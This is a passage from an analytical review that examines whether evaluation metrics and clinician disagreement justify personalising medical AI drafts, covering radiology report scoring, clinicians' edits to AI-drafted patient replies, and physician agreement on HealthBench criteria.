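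The rewrites can also change which model comes first. On the MIMIC-CXR dataset, RadCliQ-v1 ranks the model Libra first and CheXOne third. When the references are rewritten to list only the key abnormalities, CheXOne comes first and Libra second. Of the 12 kinds of rewrite, six put CheXOne significantly ahead of Libra, four produced a statistical tie, and two left Libra significantly ahead. A hospital choosing between the two on this evidence would in effect be choosing the model that writes more like the radiologists behind MIMIC-CXR. Flamingo-CXR's automatic scores may also reflect similarity in writing style.

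But this pair is an extreme case. Across 144 comparisons, each between two models on the same dataset, a typical rewrite both reversed the order and changed the statistical verdict in 7.0% (about ten) under RadCliQ-v1, 7.6% under RadGraph-F1 and 4.7% under RaTEScore. Combining several style changes generally caused more reversals, although some changes cancelled out. Most conclusions about which model is better would therefore hold under a different reporting convention, but those about closely matched models might not.

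Other experiments support this, though some exaggerate the effect. *ReXamine-Global* (Banerjee, Saenz and colleagues, 2024) used 240 reports from hospitals in six countries. GPT-4 rewrote each report in a standard style, then inserted errors to imitate an AI draft. Six of the seven metrics tested scored the draft significantly better against the restyled report than against the original, at every hospital. However, GPT-4 had made the draft from the restyled report and had been told to leave most lines unchanged, so the comparison rewards copied sentences as well as similar style. Jeong's team avoided this problem by scoring reports that models had written from the images.

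*ReEvalMed* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested metrics on 400 pairs of reports that differed in either a harmless or a clinically serious way. ROUGE-L gave the serious errors an average of 88 out of 100 and the harmless changes 66. GREEN gave them 74 and 75, so on average it barely distinguished them. The test was somewhat biased against measures of overlap, because the researchers kept plenty of unchanged text around the serious errors and deliberately removed it around many of the harmless changes. *Beyond Fluency* (2026), a study of spine MRI reports, found a smaller gap in the same direction. Superficial changes of structure lowered BERTScore by 11.5%, while reversing a negation lowered it by 6.6%.

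### Fixing the metric instead

CRIMSON's stability is good evidence against the need for personalisation, at least in evaluation. Under CRIMSON, the rewrites rarely reversed the order of two models in a way that also changed the statistical conclusion. If the problem is that a metric mistakes differences in wording for errors, a better metric solves it for every hospital and requires no ratings from individual radiologists.

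The score in *CRIMSON* (Baharoon, Heintz and colleagues, 2026) is stable because it leaves out findings that radiologists report inconsistently. It excludes normal findings altogether for this reason. Each abnormal finding gets a weight: 1 if it is urgent, 0.5 if it calls for action but is not urgent, 0.25 if it is only worth documenting, and 0 if it is expected or benign, such as a worn spine in an old patient. Expected and benign findings get 0 also because radiologists vary so much in whether they mention them.

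If the CheXagent report mentions no abnormality and the granuloma is the only one in the two references, CRIMSON gives the same score against both, even if they describe the normal findings in different styles. That score depends entirely on a medical judgement about the granuloma. It is 0 if the granuloma counts as worth documenting, because the AI report omits the only finding that matters, and 1 if it counts as benign, because there was nothing to find.

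Radiologists don't fully agree on such judgements. When CRIMSON and a radiologist identified the same kind of error, they chose the same severity category in 75% to 82% of cases, depending on which of three radiologists was compared. The weights reflect a choice to use a single preference target for medical importance, though that choice may be quite right for a collapsed lung.

Excluding normal findings also has a drawback. After a doctor inserts a line into a large vein near the lung, "no pneumothorax" may be the most useful sentence in the report, but CRIMSON gives no credit for it. The metric also can't help a department that cares about how its reports read. *Corpus Characterization and Inverse Constitutional Fine-Tuning for Style-Aware Radiology Reports* (2026) argues that conformity to radiologists' writing style is a neglected part of report quality, and notes that poor communication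 is a common ground for malpractice suits. The malpractice point supports clarity more than conformity, since a report can follow every local custom and still be unclear.

Stability alone is a poor reason to trust a metric, since one that gave every report the same score would be perfectly stable. *CTest-Metric* (Sharma, Bejar and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from CT reports. Scores from CRG, which checks only which abnormalities a report includes, hardly changed when a language model rephrased the reports. But on 175 cases where the metrics conflicted, CRG's scores correlated negatively with experts' ratings. GREEN was also fairly stable under rephrasing, and its scores had the highest correlation with the experts' ratings, at 0.70. The kind of change probably helps explain why GREEN did better here than in Jeong's study, since rephrasing a sentence is easier for a metric to handle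 than removing half the normal findings.

CRIMSON passes this test but does little better than GREEN. Across four sets of reports, its correlation with radiologists' counts of significant errors was 0.61 to 0.71, compared with 0.62 to 0.70 for GREEN. Those counts are averages over six radiologists who often disagreed. Li and colleagues calculated that the average correlation between pairs of radiologists was 0.32 to 0.55 for serious false findings, depending on the set, and 0.16 to 0.24 for harmless ones. An automatic metric validated against the average could track it closely and still misrepresent each radiologist's judgements.

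Reports can also be scored without a reference report. *RadRef* compares a report with what an image-reading model detects in the X-ray, and maps differently worded findings to the same list of 69 terms. When two reports on the same X-ray were compared, its scores matched the radiologists' ranking 73.1% of the time, excluding ties, compared with 76.9% for CRIMSON and 50.2% for ROUGE-L. This method removes the effect of the reference writer's vocabulary, but some style preferences remain. A report earns credit for correctly ruling out an abnormality but none for leaving it unmentioned, so a radiologist who omits normal findings will score lower than one who lists them.

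### Choosing the references

Jeong and colleagues recommend that a hospital considering a model test it against references that follow the hospital's own conventions, because following those conventions may be part of what makes a report good. They recommend that researchers comparing models in general use several clinically equivalent references in different styles, and report how much the scores and rankings vary.

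The first recommendation assumes that the hospital has conventions. A department with an agreed note format can easily supply suitable references, but one whose radiologists each write differently would have to choose whose reports to use. The study cannot show how common each situation is. A language model generated its styles from a taxonomy, mostly one change at a time, rather than from samples of what particular hospitals or radiologists write. The study therefore shows how far a change of convention *could* move a score. It has no data on whether a radiologist's habits persist from month to month, or on how long anyone would spend editing a draft in an unfamiliar style. The radiologists who checked the rewrites were told that "realistic" did not mean they would write the report that way themselves. That was sensible for validating the method, but it meant they were not asked whether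 they would write that way, and personalisation depends on that.

Some evidence for the second recommendation comes from outside medicine. *References Matter* (2025) examined three collections of texts, mostly news, for which several people had each written a summary. With a single reference, ROUGE rankings of summarisation systems often changed depending on whose summary was used. More references generally made the rankings steadier, but on one collection, when ROUGE scored each summary against its closest match, it needed five to ten references to become as stable as BERTScore was with one. Averaging over the references was steadier than taking the closest match. With clinical text, this choice also affects which drafts score well, because the closest match accepts a draft that suits any one convention, while the average favours a compromise.

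Using more references improved the correlation between the scores and human ratings for older summarisation systems, but made no difference or slightly reduced it for summaries from newer language models. *References Matter* also found that summaries by language models vary less than those by people. ReREF's alternatives all come from one model, so a set of them may cover a narrower range of styles than the same number of reports from different hospitals.

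## Several clinicians answering the same patient messages

A language model wrote all the alternative versions in the experiment with rewritten references. In *How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?*, Seegmiller, Gatto and colleagues (2026) instead had three clinicians each answer the same 40 messages, which imitate those that patients send to a clinic through its online portal. The researchers wanted to know how much work an AI draft would save the clinician. The three clinicians wrote very different replies, and the researchers concluded that models must adapt to individual clinicians. The finding is sound, but it falls well short of supporting that conclusion.

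### Counting the edits

Seegmiller and colleagues treat the clinician's own reply as the finished text, and count the changes that would turn the draft into it. Their content score works as follows:

1. A program splits the clinician's reply into sentences.
2. For each sentence, a judge model looks for content in the draft that the clinician would not have to rewrite. If it finds any, the sentence is a match. If not, the clinician has to add the sentence.
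3. The program removes the matched content from the draft. The clinician has to delete every sentence that remains.

Precision is the share of the draft that can stay, and recall is the share of the clinician's reply that the draft already covers. The *edit-F1 score* combines them into a kind of average that is low if either is low:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose the draft has six sentences, the clinician's reply has four, and two match. The clinician must delete four sentences and add two. Precision is 0.33 (2/6), recall is 0.50 (2/4), and F1 is 0.40.

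The researchers interpret F1 as the expected reduction in editing load, so this draft would save 40%. That is true only if the clinician would otherwise delete all six sentences one by one and then write four new ones, which takes ten operations instead of six. A clinician with a blank page would only write four sentences. Compared with that, the draft saves writing two sentences but requires four deletions, so it helps only if deleting a sentence takes less than half the effort of writing one. This comparison ignores the time spent reading the draft.

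The judge model is fairly lenient about wording. In one example that clinicians verified, it matched a question about whether the patient had eaten anything unusual to a drafted question about recent changes in diet or stress. The content score therefore mostly reflects what a clinician chooses to say, and much less their stylistic preferences. The judge agreed with human annotators on 96% of 50 test sentences, but the test compared clinicians' sentences with AI drafts, so it doesn't show how well the judge compares sentences from two clinicians.

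A looser theme score measures how well the themes of the draft match those of the reply. Another model labels each sentence with one of eight themes, such as empathy, questions about symptoms, or logistics, so a question about fever has the same theme as a question about dizziness even though their content differs.

### A colleague's reply as a draft

One of the three clinicians was a primary care physician with more than 15 years of experience, and the others were nurses with at least five. The researchers used each clinician's reply as a draft for each of the other two, which gave six ordered pairs of clinicians and 240 comparisons.

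| Source of the draft | Content precision | Content recall | Content F1 | Theme F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Another clinician | 0.26 | 0.25 | 0.24 | 0.62 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, prompted with the themes | 0.20 | 0.43 | 0.26 | 0.64 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, simple prompt | 0.17 | 0.40 | 0.23 | 0.54 |
| Three small models, simple prompt | 0.12 | 0.31 | 0.16 | 0.47 |

By this measure, the best model's draft is about as useful to a clinician as a colleague's reply. The model's 0.02 lead means little, especially as the researchers scored the model on 100 messages and the clinicians on only 40.

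Gemini's draft and a colleague's reply have similar F1 scores but need different editing. Gemini's draft covers 43% of what the clinician wanted to say, compared with 25% for a colleague's reply, but the ratio of recall to precision implies that Gemini's draft is about twice as long as the clinician's own reply. On these averages, editing Gemini's draft takes less effort than writing from scratch only if deleting a sentence takes less than about a quarter of the effort of writing one. For a colleague's reply, the threshold is about a third.

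Seegmiller and colleagues argue that variation between clinicians limits any model specialised only for the task, so models should specialise for the person. But a shared model could score higher than 0.24. Suppose three clinicians each write four sentences, two that appear in all three replies and two that appear only in their own. Any one reply scores 0.50 as a draft for another clinician. A draft with only the two common sentences has a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.50, so it scores 0.67 for all three. A colleague's reply is a poor draft partly because the clinician has to remove the colleague's personal additions, which a shared model could leave out.

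The more serious gap is that no clinician answered the same message twice. Second replies would have tested stability, as repeat ratings do. If a clinician's second reply scored 0.80 against the first, most of the difference between clinicians would be stable, and a personalised model would have much to learn from it. If it scored 0.30, even a perfect imitation of that clinician would save little more editing than a colleague's reply.

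The answers probably vary a fair amount by chance. The messages are semi-synthetic (a language model generated them from a few real ones), and some are vague. In one, a patient feels weak, finds everyday activities harder and asks what might be causing it. Clinician A asks where the weakness is, whether it comes and goes, and whether the patient has checked their blood pressure. Clinician B asks about fever, weight loss, blood in the stool and foods that trigger the symptoms. Both ask how long it has been going on, tell the patient to book an appointment, and explain when to seek emergency care. There must be dozens of reasonable questions to ask about weakness, and Clinician A might well choose different ones next month.

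Clinician A might also have been happy to send Clinician B's reply. The researchers didn't ask, so a low score can mean either that the clinicians disagreed or that there were several good answers.

The survey's design may also have widened the differences. It asked the clinicians what they would include if they had unlimited time, and gave them a separate text box for each of eight themes. They probably wrote things they would skip when replying between appointments.

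However, the paper's examples contain some evidence of stable habits. In replies to three different messages, B repeats four questions word for word, and A always opens with almost the same expression of sympathy. But these are only three messages, chosen by the researchers, and a saved template could reproduce such habits without a model. Seegmiller and colleagues note that clinicians' real replies often contain standard passages of this kind.

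### Themes that divided the clinicians

When the clinicians' replies were scored against each other by theme, the scores were lowest for contingency planning (telling the patient what to do if things get worse), at 0.06, and treatment planning, at 0.07. Seegmiller and colleagues present both low scores as evidence of clinicians' individuality, but their counts of how often all three clinicians included or omitted each theme support that interpretation for only one of the two.

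| Theme | All three included it | All three omitted it | Split | Theme F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Symptom questions | 53% | 0% | 47% | 0.80 |
| Medication questions | 20% | 0% | 80% | 0.53 |
| Care coordination | 0% | 33% | 67% | 0.15 |
| Contingency planning | 0% | 47% | 53% | 0.06 |
| Treatment planning | 0% | 93% | 7% | 0.07 |

The clinicians agreed more on treatment planning than on any other theme, because all three left it out of 93% of their replies. F1 does not count shared omissions, so the score depends on about three messages. The researchers attribute the omissions to a reluctance to treat patients through the portal, which all three clinicians evidently shared.

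The clinicians did disagree about contingency planning. In discussions with the researchers, some said that the benefit of a contingency plan doesn't outweigh the burden it places on the patient. This is partly a medical judgement about how likely the patient is to get worse, and partly a view of how much information a worried person can use. A patient who isn't given the plan has less information, so the disagreement isn't about style.

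The figure of 0.06 is probably too low, though. By a rough calculation, it implies that two clinicians both gave a contingency plan in reply to only one or two of the 40 messages. Yet in two of the three published examples, both A and B tell the patient what to do if symptoms worsen. The error may come from the model that labels the themes, which had an F1 of only 0.67 on contingency planning in testing. The content scores by theme can't be used to check this, because the paper gives two conflicting sets, with 0.24 for contingency planning in one and 0.64 in the other.

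The study also included only one physician and two nurses, so it can't separate personal differences from differences between professions. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025), which analysed how 75 health professionals in New York used AI drafts, suggests that profession matters, as physicians favoured shorter drafts and clinical support staff favoured more empathetic ones. A hospital could accommodate those preferences with one version for each role, which is far cheaper than one for each clinician.

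### Adapting to the task

The study did not test personalisation. It compared a simple prompt with four methods of adaptation:

- a prompt that lists the eight themes;
- a prompt that includes the five most similar past messages with their real replies;
- fine-tuning (further training) on 144,000 past conversations from one health system;
- fine-tuning followed by preference training, in which the model learns to favour replies that another model has improved on a given theme over replies it has spoiled.

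None of these methods uses the clinician's identity. The retrieval method chooses past replies by the similarity of the message and the patient's chart, and fine-tuning pools everyone's replies. The appendices don't describe a model fitted to a named clinician either, so the clinician whose reply the model is supposed to predict remains hidden context.

These shared methods worked best where the models differed from clinicians in general. With the simple prompt, the small models asked about symptoms in 2% of their replies, compared with 36% for clinicians, and offered treatment plans in 82%, compared with 19%. Preference training raised the models' rate of symptom questions to 29% and lowered their rate of treatment plans to 31%. On the public dataset, it raised the theme score for symptom questions from 0.17 to 0.79, close to the 0.80 that clinicians scored against each other. Failing to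 ask questions was among the models' worst faults, and the researchers largely fixed it without knowing anything about individual clinicians.

A Dartmouth article, *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026), gives an example of this fault. A 32-year-old woman on an acid reflux drug wrote about constant nausea, and the portal's AI drafted a reply saying the drug might require some changes to her diet. Her physician replaced the draft with a question about whether she could be pregnant. At least some other physicians would probably have wanted to ask this too.

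The same article attributes a 33% gain in accuracy and a 26% reduction in editing to adapting to "how individual physicians communicate". The study supports neither attribution. The 33% is the relative improvement from theme-driven adaptation, consistent with the average content score rising from about 0.12 to 0.16. The 26% is Gemini's score of 0.26 with the theme prompt, compared with 0.23 without it.

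Besides Gemini 2.5 Pro, the researchers tested Claude 4.5 Sonnet, GPT-OSS and three models small enough for a hospital to run itself. Newer models released since then may well score higher. That would not change the clinicians' score of 0.24, but it would make edit-F1 harder to interpret, because the metric lowers a draft's score wherever the draft improves on the clinician's own reply.

### What clinicians do with a real draft

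*Editing with AI* (Sharma, Ramjee and colleagues, 2025) shows that clinicians can leave a draft unchanged even when it differs greatly from what a clinician would write. Nine eye surgeons in India answered 144 common questions about cataract surgery. For each question, one surgeon wrote an answer from scratch, another could edit a GPT-4o draft directly, and a third could tell the model what to change. Answers written from scratch averaged 90 characters, and those from direct editing averaged 335. The surgeons who could edit directly changed only 34 of the 144 drafts (23.6%), whereas a measure like edit-F1 would predict heavy deletions.

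Other surgeons, who did not know how their colleagues had produced the answers, rated those from both AI-assisted methods as more accurate, more complete and less likely to cause harm than those written from scratch. This is a problem for training a model to reproduce what each clinician would have written unaided, because the clinicians' own text was the worse preference target here.

But clinicians sometimes leave a draft unchanged even when they disagree with it. One surgeon left in advice to wait one week before washing the hair, though he would have said two, because it was "not completely wrong". A count of his edits would miss this difference in medical judgement, and a model personalised from edits alone would be trained as if he agreed with the advice. Medical Economics, a trade magazine, describes a simulation in which all but one of the physicians sent at least one reply that contained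 an error. Editing data can therefore understate clinicians' disagreement with a draft, although comparing the draft with their own text can overstate it.

In *Retrospective Comparison of Radiation Oncology Patient Message Responses* (Cao, Mastroleo and colleagues, 2026), six Mayo Clinic clinicians in four roles, with access to the patients' records, judged AI drafts for 51 messages. They compared drafts from Epic, the company that supplies the clinic's record system, with drafts from two systems the clinic manages itself. One of those used Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best model in the Dartmouth study. The clinicians judged that about 70% of the drafts from the clinic's own systems needed no editing, compared with 28% of Epic's. That 70% is much better than an edit-F1 of 0.26 would suggest. Some of the difference is probably due to access to more of the patient's record, and some to the measure used,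 since writing a draft that a clinician will accept is easier than predicting what the clinician would have written.

The six clinicians' agreement on overall quality was low to moderate. The intraclass correlation, which measures how closely raters' scores match and is 1 when they are identical, was 0.48 for Epic's drafts and 0.22 for the Gemini system's. Agreement was lowest for the drafts with the highest average rating, perhaps because there is little variation to agree about when most scores are near the top. The clinicians' scores often differed by no more than one point out of five. All the clinician groups thought drafts from the clinic's own systems needed less editing than Epic's.

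Cao and colleagues suggest that some messages may have no single correct response. The nurse, for instance, often commented that a reply should go to the treating physician before the patient saw it. Agreement was weaker on correctness (weighted kappa 0.25) than on empathy (0.61), so the disagreement went beyond tone. High ratings didn't guarantee sound advice. In one prostate cancer case, all three systems recommended a blood test every six months, which was wrong for that patient.

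Clinicians use less of the drafts in daily practice than these studies suggest. Bootsma-Robroeks, Workum and colleagues (2025), in *AI-generated draft replies to patient messages*, followed 100 clinicians at a Dutch hospital as they sent 919 replies. They started from the draft in 58% of cases, and 43% of those replies, or about a quarter of the total, kept more than a tenth of its text. The New York professionals used 19.4% of their drafts. Better prompts had raised usage there from 12% to 20%, another improvement that required no personalisation. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* found that clinicians in live pilots nearly always needed to edit the drafts, and that time savings were inconsistent. The Indian surgeons may have edited so little because they were answering general questions that didn't depend on a particular patient's history.

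*What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?* examined 200 encounters for which an AI had drafted the visit note from a recording of the conversation. Clinicians most often changed clinical facts, such as orders (40.0%) and symptoms (30.3%), and much less often changed terminology (11.6%) or language style (7.2%). A wrong lab test in a draft is wrong for every clinician, so a more accurate shared model would fix it.

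The largest individual differences appear in *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, where the average share of words each physician changed ranged from 1.9% to 69.3%. The physicians edited notes from different patients, and some of the variation is between specialties, with a median of 8.3% in family practice and 34.4% in otolaryngology (ear, nose and throat medicine). The averages also measure only how much each physician edited. A physician who rewrites two thirds of every note may have strong and consistent preferences that a model could learn, or may check the facts more carefully.

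## Physicians applying the same written criteria

The three clinicians who answered patient messages had no agreed standard for a good reply, so each could choose what to include. Physicians who mark the same reply against the same written criterion have much less freedom, yet those who did this for HealthBench, a benchmark OpenAI released in 2025, often disagreed. Hardly any of the disagreement came from some physicians being stricter than others.

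HealthBench has 5,000 simulated conversations in which a patient or clinician asks an AI model about health. According to Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench*, OpenAI built it with 262 physicians who had practised in 60 countries, and it has 48,562 criteria for judging the replies. *JHealthBench-L* (Hisada, Orimo and colleagues, 2026), which adapts part of HealthBench for Japan, explains the scoring. Each criterion has positive points for something a reply should contain or negative points for an error or a danger. A reply's score is the total points for the criteria it meets, divided by the highest possible total.

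Most criteria apply to a single conversation, but 34 *consensus criteria* apply to many. These cover behaviour such as referring emergencies, asking for missing information and hedging. For the consensus criteria, 186 physicians gave 60,896 verdicts of "met" or "not met" on 29,511 cases, where a case is one conversation, one reply and one criterion. In 94.1% of cases, exactly two physicians gave a verdict.

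The physicians disagreed on 22.5% of cases. They chose "met" 77% of the time, so two physicians choosing at random at that rate would disagree on about 35%. Krippendorff's alpha is therefore roughly 0.38, which is low for raters applying a written criterion. The Japanese physicians in the study by Hisada and colleagues did only a little better, with a kappa of 0.51 and agreement on 75.6% of 911 verdicts.

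All of these texts are answers to health questions. They resemble replies to patient messages much more than radiology reports or visit notes, so the results provide little evidence about how doctors react to the style of a clinical document.

### How much depends on the physician

In February 2026, Borgohain and Mariathas published an analysis of where the variation in these verdicts comes from. It works like this:

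1. Code each verdict as 1 for "met" and 0 for "not met".
2. Estimate how far each physician's verdicts lie above or below the average. This is the physician's leniency.
3. Do the same for each criterion, since some are easier to meet than others.
4. Treat whatever is left of each verdict as the residual.
5. Calculate the variance of each part and divide it by the total.

| Component | Variance | Share of total | Standard deviation |
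|---|---|---|---|
| Physician | 0.0043 | 2.4% | 7 percentage points |
| Criterion | 0.0286 | 15.8% | 17 percentage points |
| Residual | 0.1477 | 81.8% | 38 percentage points |

The last column is the square root of the variance. A physician one standard deviation more lenient than average chooses "met" about 83% of the time instead of 76%.

This is the best evidence so far against simple personalisation. A model that learned only how strict each physician tends to be would explain almost none of the variation. When Borgohain and Mariathas removed the votes of seven physicians they had identified as outliers, the disagreement rate changed by only 0.06 percentage points. Physicians did not disagree less on cases in their own specialty, but the researchers had to guess each physician's specialty from the cases that physician had marked, so they could easily have missed an effect. Disagreement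 also varied little by medical field, at 20.8% for family medicine and 24.1% for emergency medicine.

Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026) found a similar result in *ClinConsensus*, a Chinese benchmark. Two groups of physicians, one mostly residents and the other mostly attending physicians, judged whether AI answers met written criteria in the same 82,500 cases. The resident group chose "met" 51.0% of the time and the attending group 54.3%, so seniority made little difference to leniency.

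But leniency is a poor measure of personal preference. Suppose one physician fails every reply that omits a contingency plan, and another fails every reply that includes one because it frightens the patient. If half the replies include a plan, each physician passes 50% of the replies, and they disagree on every case. Because they are equally lenient, the physician component in this analysis would be zero, and all of their disagreement would end up in the residual. A separate model fitted to each physician would predict every verdict correctly, while a shared model could do no better than 50%.

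### What the residual contains

Studies of agreement usually divide ratings more finely. *When Can We Trust LLMs in Mental Health?* (2025) sets out the standard version, in which the rating of item *i* by rater *j* is the overall average plus four effects:

Yᵢⱼ = μ + αᵢ + βⱼ + (αβ)ᵢⱼ + εᵢⱼ

Here αᵢ is the quality of the item, βⱼ is the rater's leniency (level noise), the interaction (αβ)ᵢⱼ is stable pattern noise, and εᵢⱼ is occasion noise. The HealthBench analysis has terms for the physician and the criterion but none for the case. Its residual therefore combines real differences between replies, physicians' individual responses to them, and occasion noise.

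The first of these is a difference between the replies, not disagreement between physicians. When one reply clearly tells the patient to call an ambulance and another doesn't mention it, two physicians can both give the first a 1 and the second a 0, and the difference in scores still adds to the residual.

The total variance in the physicians' verdicts, 0.181, can be roughly divided into variance within cases and variance between cases. Borgohain and Mariathas report that two physicians marking the same case disagree with a probability of about 0.220. The difference between two verdicts is 1 when they conflict and 0 when they match, so the average squared difference is also about 0.220. This is twice the variance within a case, which is therefore about 0.110. The remaining variance, about 0.071, is between cases.

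| Source of variation | Variance | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Differences between criteria | 0.029 | 16% |
| Differences between replies to the same criterion | 0.042 | 23% |
| Physicians' leniency | 0.004 | 2% |
| Physicians' responses to particular cases, and occasion noise | 0.106 | 58% |

Leniency accounts for about 4% of the variance within cases (0.0043 out of 0.110). This is the fairer figure because it excludes everything the physicians agreed on, and it is still tiny. Borgohain and Mariathas interpret the whole 81.8% residual as pattern noise plus occasion noise, but more than a quarter of it is probably neither.

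They also compare their 2.4% with the 0.43 reported in *MedHELM* (2025), a collection of medical benchmarks, and suggest that yes-or-no verdicts may hide differences that a finer scale would reveal. But the two numbers measure nearly opposite things. The 2.4% is the size of the differences in physicians' leniency, which MedHELM removed before calculating how well pairs of clinicians agreed. A high value of the first would therefore mean disagreement, while a high value of the second means agreement. HealthBench's closest equivalent to the MedHELM figure is the share of variance that lies between cases, about 0.39. MedHELM's 0.43 is for the average of two clinicians and corresponds to about 0.27 for one, so by this comparison the HealthBench physicians agreed reasonably well.

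### Looking for lasting habits

Personalisation depends on the last row of the table, which is the least understood. A habit useful for personalisation would appear as an interaction between physician and criterion. For example, one physician might be regularly stricter than colleagues about emergency referrals but no stricter about anything else. A model could learn that habit and apply it to new patients.

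Borgohain and Mariathas added a physician-by-criterion term and report the result briefly in their limitations section. The criterion component fell by half, and the residual did not change. Taken literally, this result means that physicians' habits on specific criteria have a variance of about 0.014, which would be 13% of the variance within cases and more than three times the contribution of leniency.

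The literal reading is doubtful, though. In a standard model without the extra term, a physician's unusual strictness on one criterion goes mostly into the residual, so adding the term should have made the residual smaller. A model that contains the same term twice would be expected to split the criterion component evenly, and this duplication could happen if the software had estimated each criterion's effect separately for each physician. The paper acknowledges that its model is not *fully crossed*, meaning that it does not estimate one effect per criterion shared by all physicians, alongside one effect per physician. If this explanation is right, the original 15.8% already mixes the difficulty of the criteria with physicians' individual habits in reading them, and the size of those habits is unknown.

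The existing data could largely answer this question. Physicians gave an average of about 330 verdicts each, or roughly ten per criterion. A researcher could split a physician's verdicts on one criterion into two halves and check whether being stricter than the other graders in the first half predicts being stricter in the second.

Measuring occasion noise requires new ratings, because no physician marked the same case twice. Borgohain and Mariathas guess that it could make up 20% to 40% of the residual, based on a study of breast biopsies. Pathologists in that study who had diagnosed atypia (abnormal cells that are not cancer) gave the same diagnosis on a second reading only 53% of the time. If the guess is right, about 40% to 70% of the variance within cases comes from verdicts that a physician would repeat.

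A personalised model can't necessarily learn from a repeatable verdict. A physician might fail a reply today and again next month because it recommends a drug that once harmed one of their patients. That verdict is stable, but it won't help the model with a reply about a sprained ankle. The model can only use a reason that recurs across cases. Borgohain and Mariathas point to an old finding in medical education called *case specificity*, which is that how well a doctor handles one case is a poor guide to how well the same doctor handles the next. If physicians' preferences are as specific as their performance, most of the stable differences between them won't carry over to new text.

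The researchers also tried to predict which cases would divide physicians. A model using simple features, such as the length of the reply and the wording of the criterion, reached an AUC of 0.58, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Models using numerical representations of the full text did no better than guessing. These results suggest that contested replies would be hard to flag automatically. They are weaker evidence against personalisation, because the models did not know who was grading. In the contingency-plan example, the physicians split on every case, so a model that did not know who they were would have nothing to predict.

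### When the question leaves something out

The clearest pattern in the data concerns the questions. A separate group of physicians had tagged some HealthBench conversations by kind of uncertainty. *Reducible* uncertainty comes from missing context or ambiguous phrasing, so more information could resolve it. *Irreducible* uncertainty is medical ambiguity that would remain even if the patient had explained everything.

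| Uncertainty in the conversation | Cases | Physicians disagreed | Odds of disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2,730 | 13.2% | 1 (baseline) |
| Irreducible only | 2,376 | 13.4% | 1.01 times |
| Some reducible | 3,420 | 28.0% | 2.55 times |

The 95% interval for missing context or ambiguous phrasing is 2.13 to 3.06, so the effect is clearly real. For medical ambiguity it is 0.82 to 1.25, which rules out a large effect but not a small one. A second set of tags supports this pattern, with physicians disagreeing on 35.3% of cases where the conversation lacked enough context and 25.8% where it had enough.

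Borgohain and Mariathas play down the practical importance of this result because the tags explain only about 3% of the variance in disagreement. That figure measures how well the tags predict whether physicians will disagree on an individual case, and it is a poor guide to how much disagreement better questions could prevent. If the cases with reducible uncertainty had the same disagreement rate as those with none, the overall rate in this sample would fall by nearly a third, from 19.2% to 13.3%.

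This assumes that the missing information causes the disagreement. The analysis does not adjust for which criterion the physicians were applying, and conversations with missing context may be judged on harder criteria. For instance, whether a reply asked for enough information is partly a matter of opinion, and criteria about seeking context had the highest disagreement rate of any group, at 30.0%.

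The result for medical ambiguity does not show that physicians agree about ambiguous cases, because they were judging whether a reply met a criterion. If the criterion is that the reply should admit uncertainty, two physicians who would treat the patient differently can both mark it as met.

Still, missing information is a plausible cause of disagreement. Suppose a patient asks only whether it is safe to take ibuprofen for back pain. One physician imagines a healthy 30-year-old and passes a short reply that says yes. Another imagines a 75-year-old with weak kidneys and fails it, though the two may have the same view of ibuprofen. A model personalised from their verdicts would learn to assume a young patient for one physician and an old patient for the other, which helps neither when the real patient is different. Adding the patient's age and kidney function to the test case would remove the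 disagreement for everyone, and the developer would only have to do it once.

Real patients also leave things out, but a clinic usually has the patient's record, and a model can ask for what is missing. Some physicians may have a stable habit of imagining the worst case, but even then it is better for a model to find out about the patient than to imitate the physician's guess.

*Contextualized Evaluations* (Malaviya, Chang and colleagues, 2024) tested the effect of context experimentally, though with lay people and general questions. People recruited online compared two chatbot responses to a vague question, with or without a list of details about what the user wanted. Three people judged each pair, and the researchers measured how often a judgement matched the majority. This rate was 2.7 to 8.7 percentage points higher with the details, reaching between 71% and 76%, but only one of the six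 increases was statistically significant. Agreement also remained poor, since three people choosing at random between two responses would score 75%, or somewhat less if they sometimes called a tie.

When people knew more about the user, they justified their choice less often by the response's style, tone or length, and more often by its content. If clinicians behave the same way, some of their apparent preferences about style arise only because they can't tell which reply would suit the patient. A developer who personalised the drafts to match those preferences would be fitting the model to a flaw in the test.

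### The wrong country

Test cases also often leave out where the patient lives, which can greatly affect whether a reply meets the criteria. Hisada and colleagues compared a plain Japanese translation of 79 HealthBench conversations and their criteria with a version that physicians had adapted to Japanese healthcare. One conversation, originally in Brazilian Portuguese, was about acute chest pain, and the translated criteria still required the reply to give Brazilian emergency numbers. None of 54 AI replies met that criterion, but 48 met it after the physicians changed the number to 119, which works in Japan.

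When a conversation was the same in both versions, adapting a criterion changed the verdict on an identical reply 17.7% of the time. Some of that is noise in the automated grader, which changed its verdict 7.3% of the time when the criterion was unchanged. The ranking of 18 models stayed mostly the same.

This difference between places is stable, so it supports some customisation, but it isn't a matter of taste. All Japanese physicians would presumably want 119, and a shared model could give everyone the right number if it knew the country.

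### Borderline replies

Physicians also disagree more about mediocre replies than about clearly good or clearly bad ones. Borgohain and Mariathas found this pattern using the share of "met" verdicts as a measure of quality.

The finding that physicians disagree most about replies of middling quality is partly true by definition. When two physicians disagree, 50% of the verdicts on that case are "met", which puts it in the middle of the quality range. Leaving the case itself out of the quality measure reduced the share of variation in disagreement that quality explained from 8.3% to 3.0%. The evidence that physicians agree is also stronger for good replies than for bad ones. Disagreement was 1.9% where more than 94% of verdicts were "met", but 38.5% where fewer than half were. That second group includes both very poor and mediocre replies, so the claim that physicians agree about bad replies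 rests mainly on the shape of the fitted curve.

Zheng and colleagues found something similar when they looked at why their two groups of physicians disagreed. The contested answers were often broadly plausible but left an important point implicit, such as when to seek emergency care or who should not take the drug. Physicians differ on whether an answer deserves credit for a point it only implies.

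If some physicians always insisted on explicit wording, they would choose "met" less often, and physicians would differ more in leniency than they do. So the threshold for how explicit the wording must be probably varies between cases or criteria. A more precise criterion would settle many of these cases without personalisation. For example, "Says to call an ambulance if the pain spreads to the arm" leaves much less room for interpretation than "gives appropriate safety advice".

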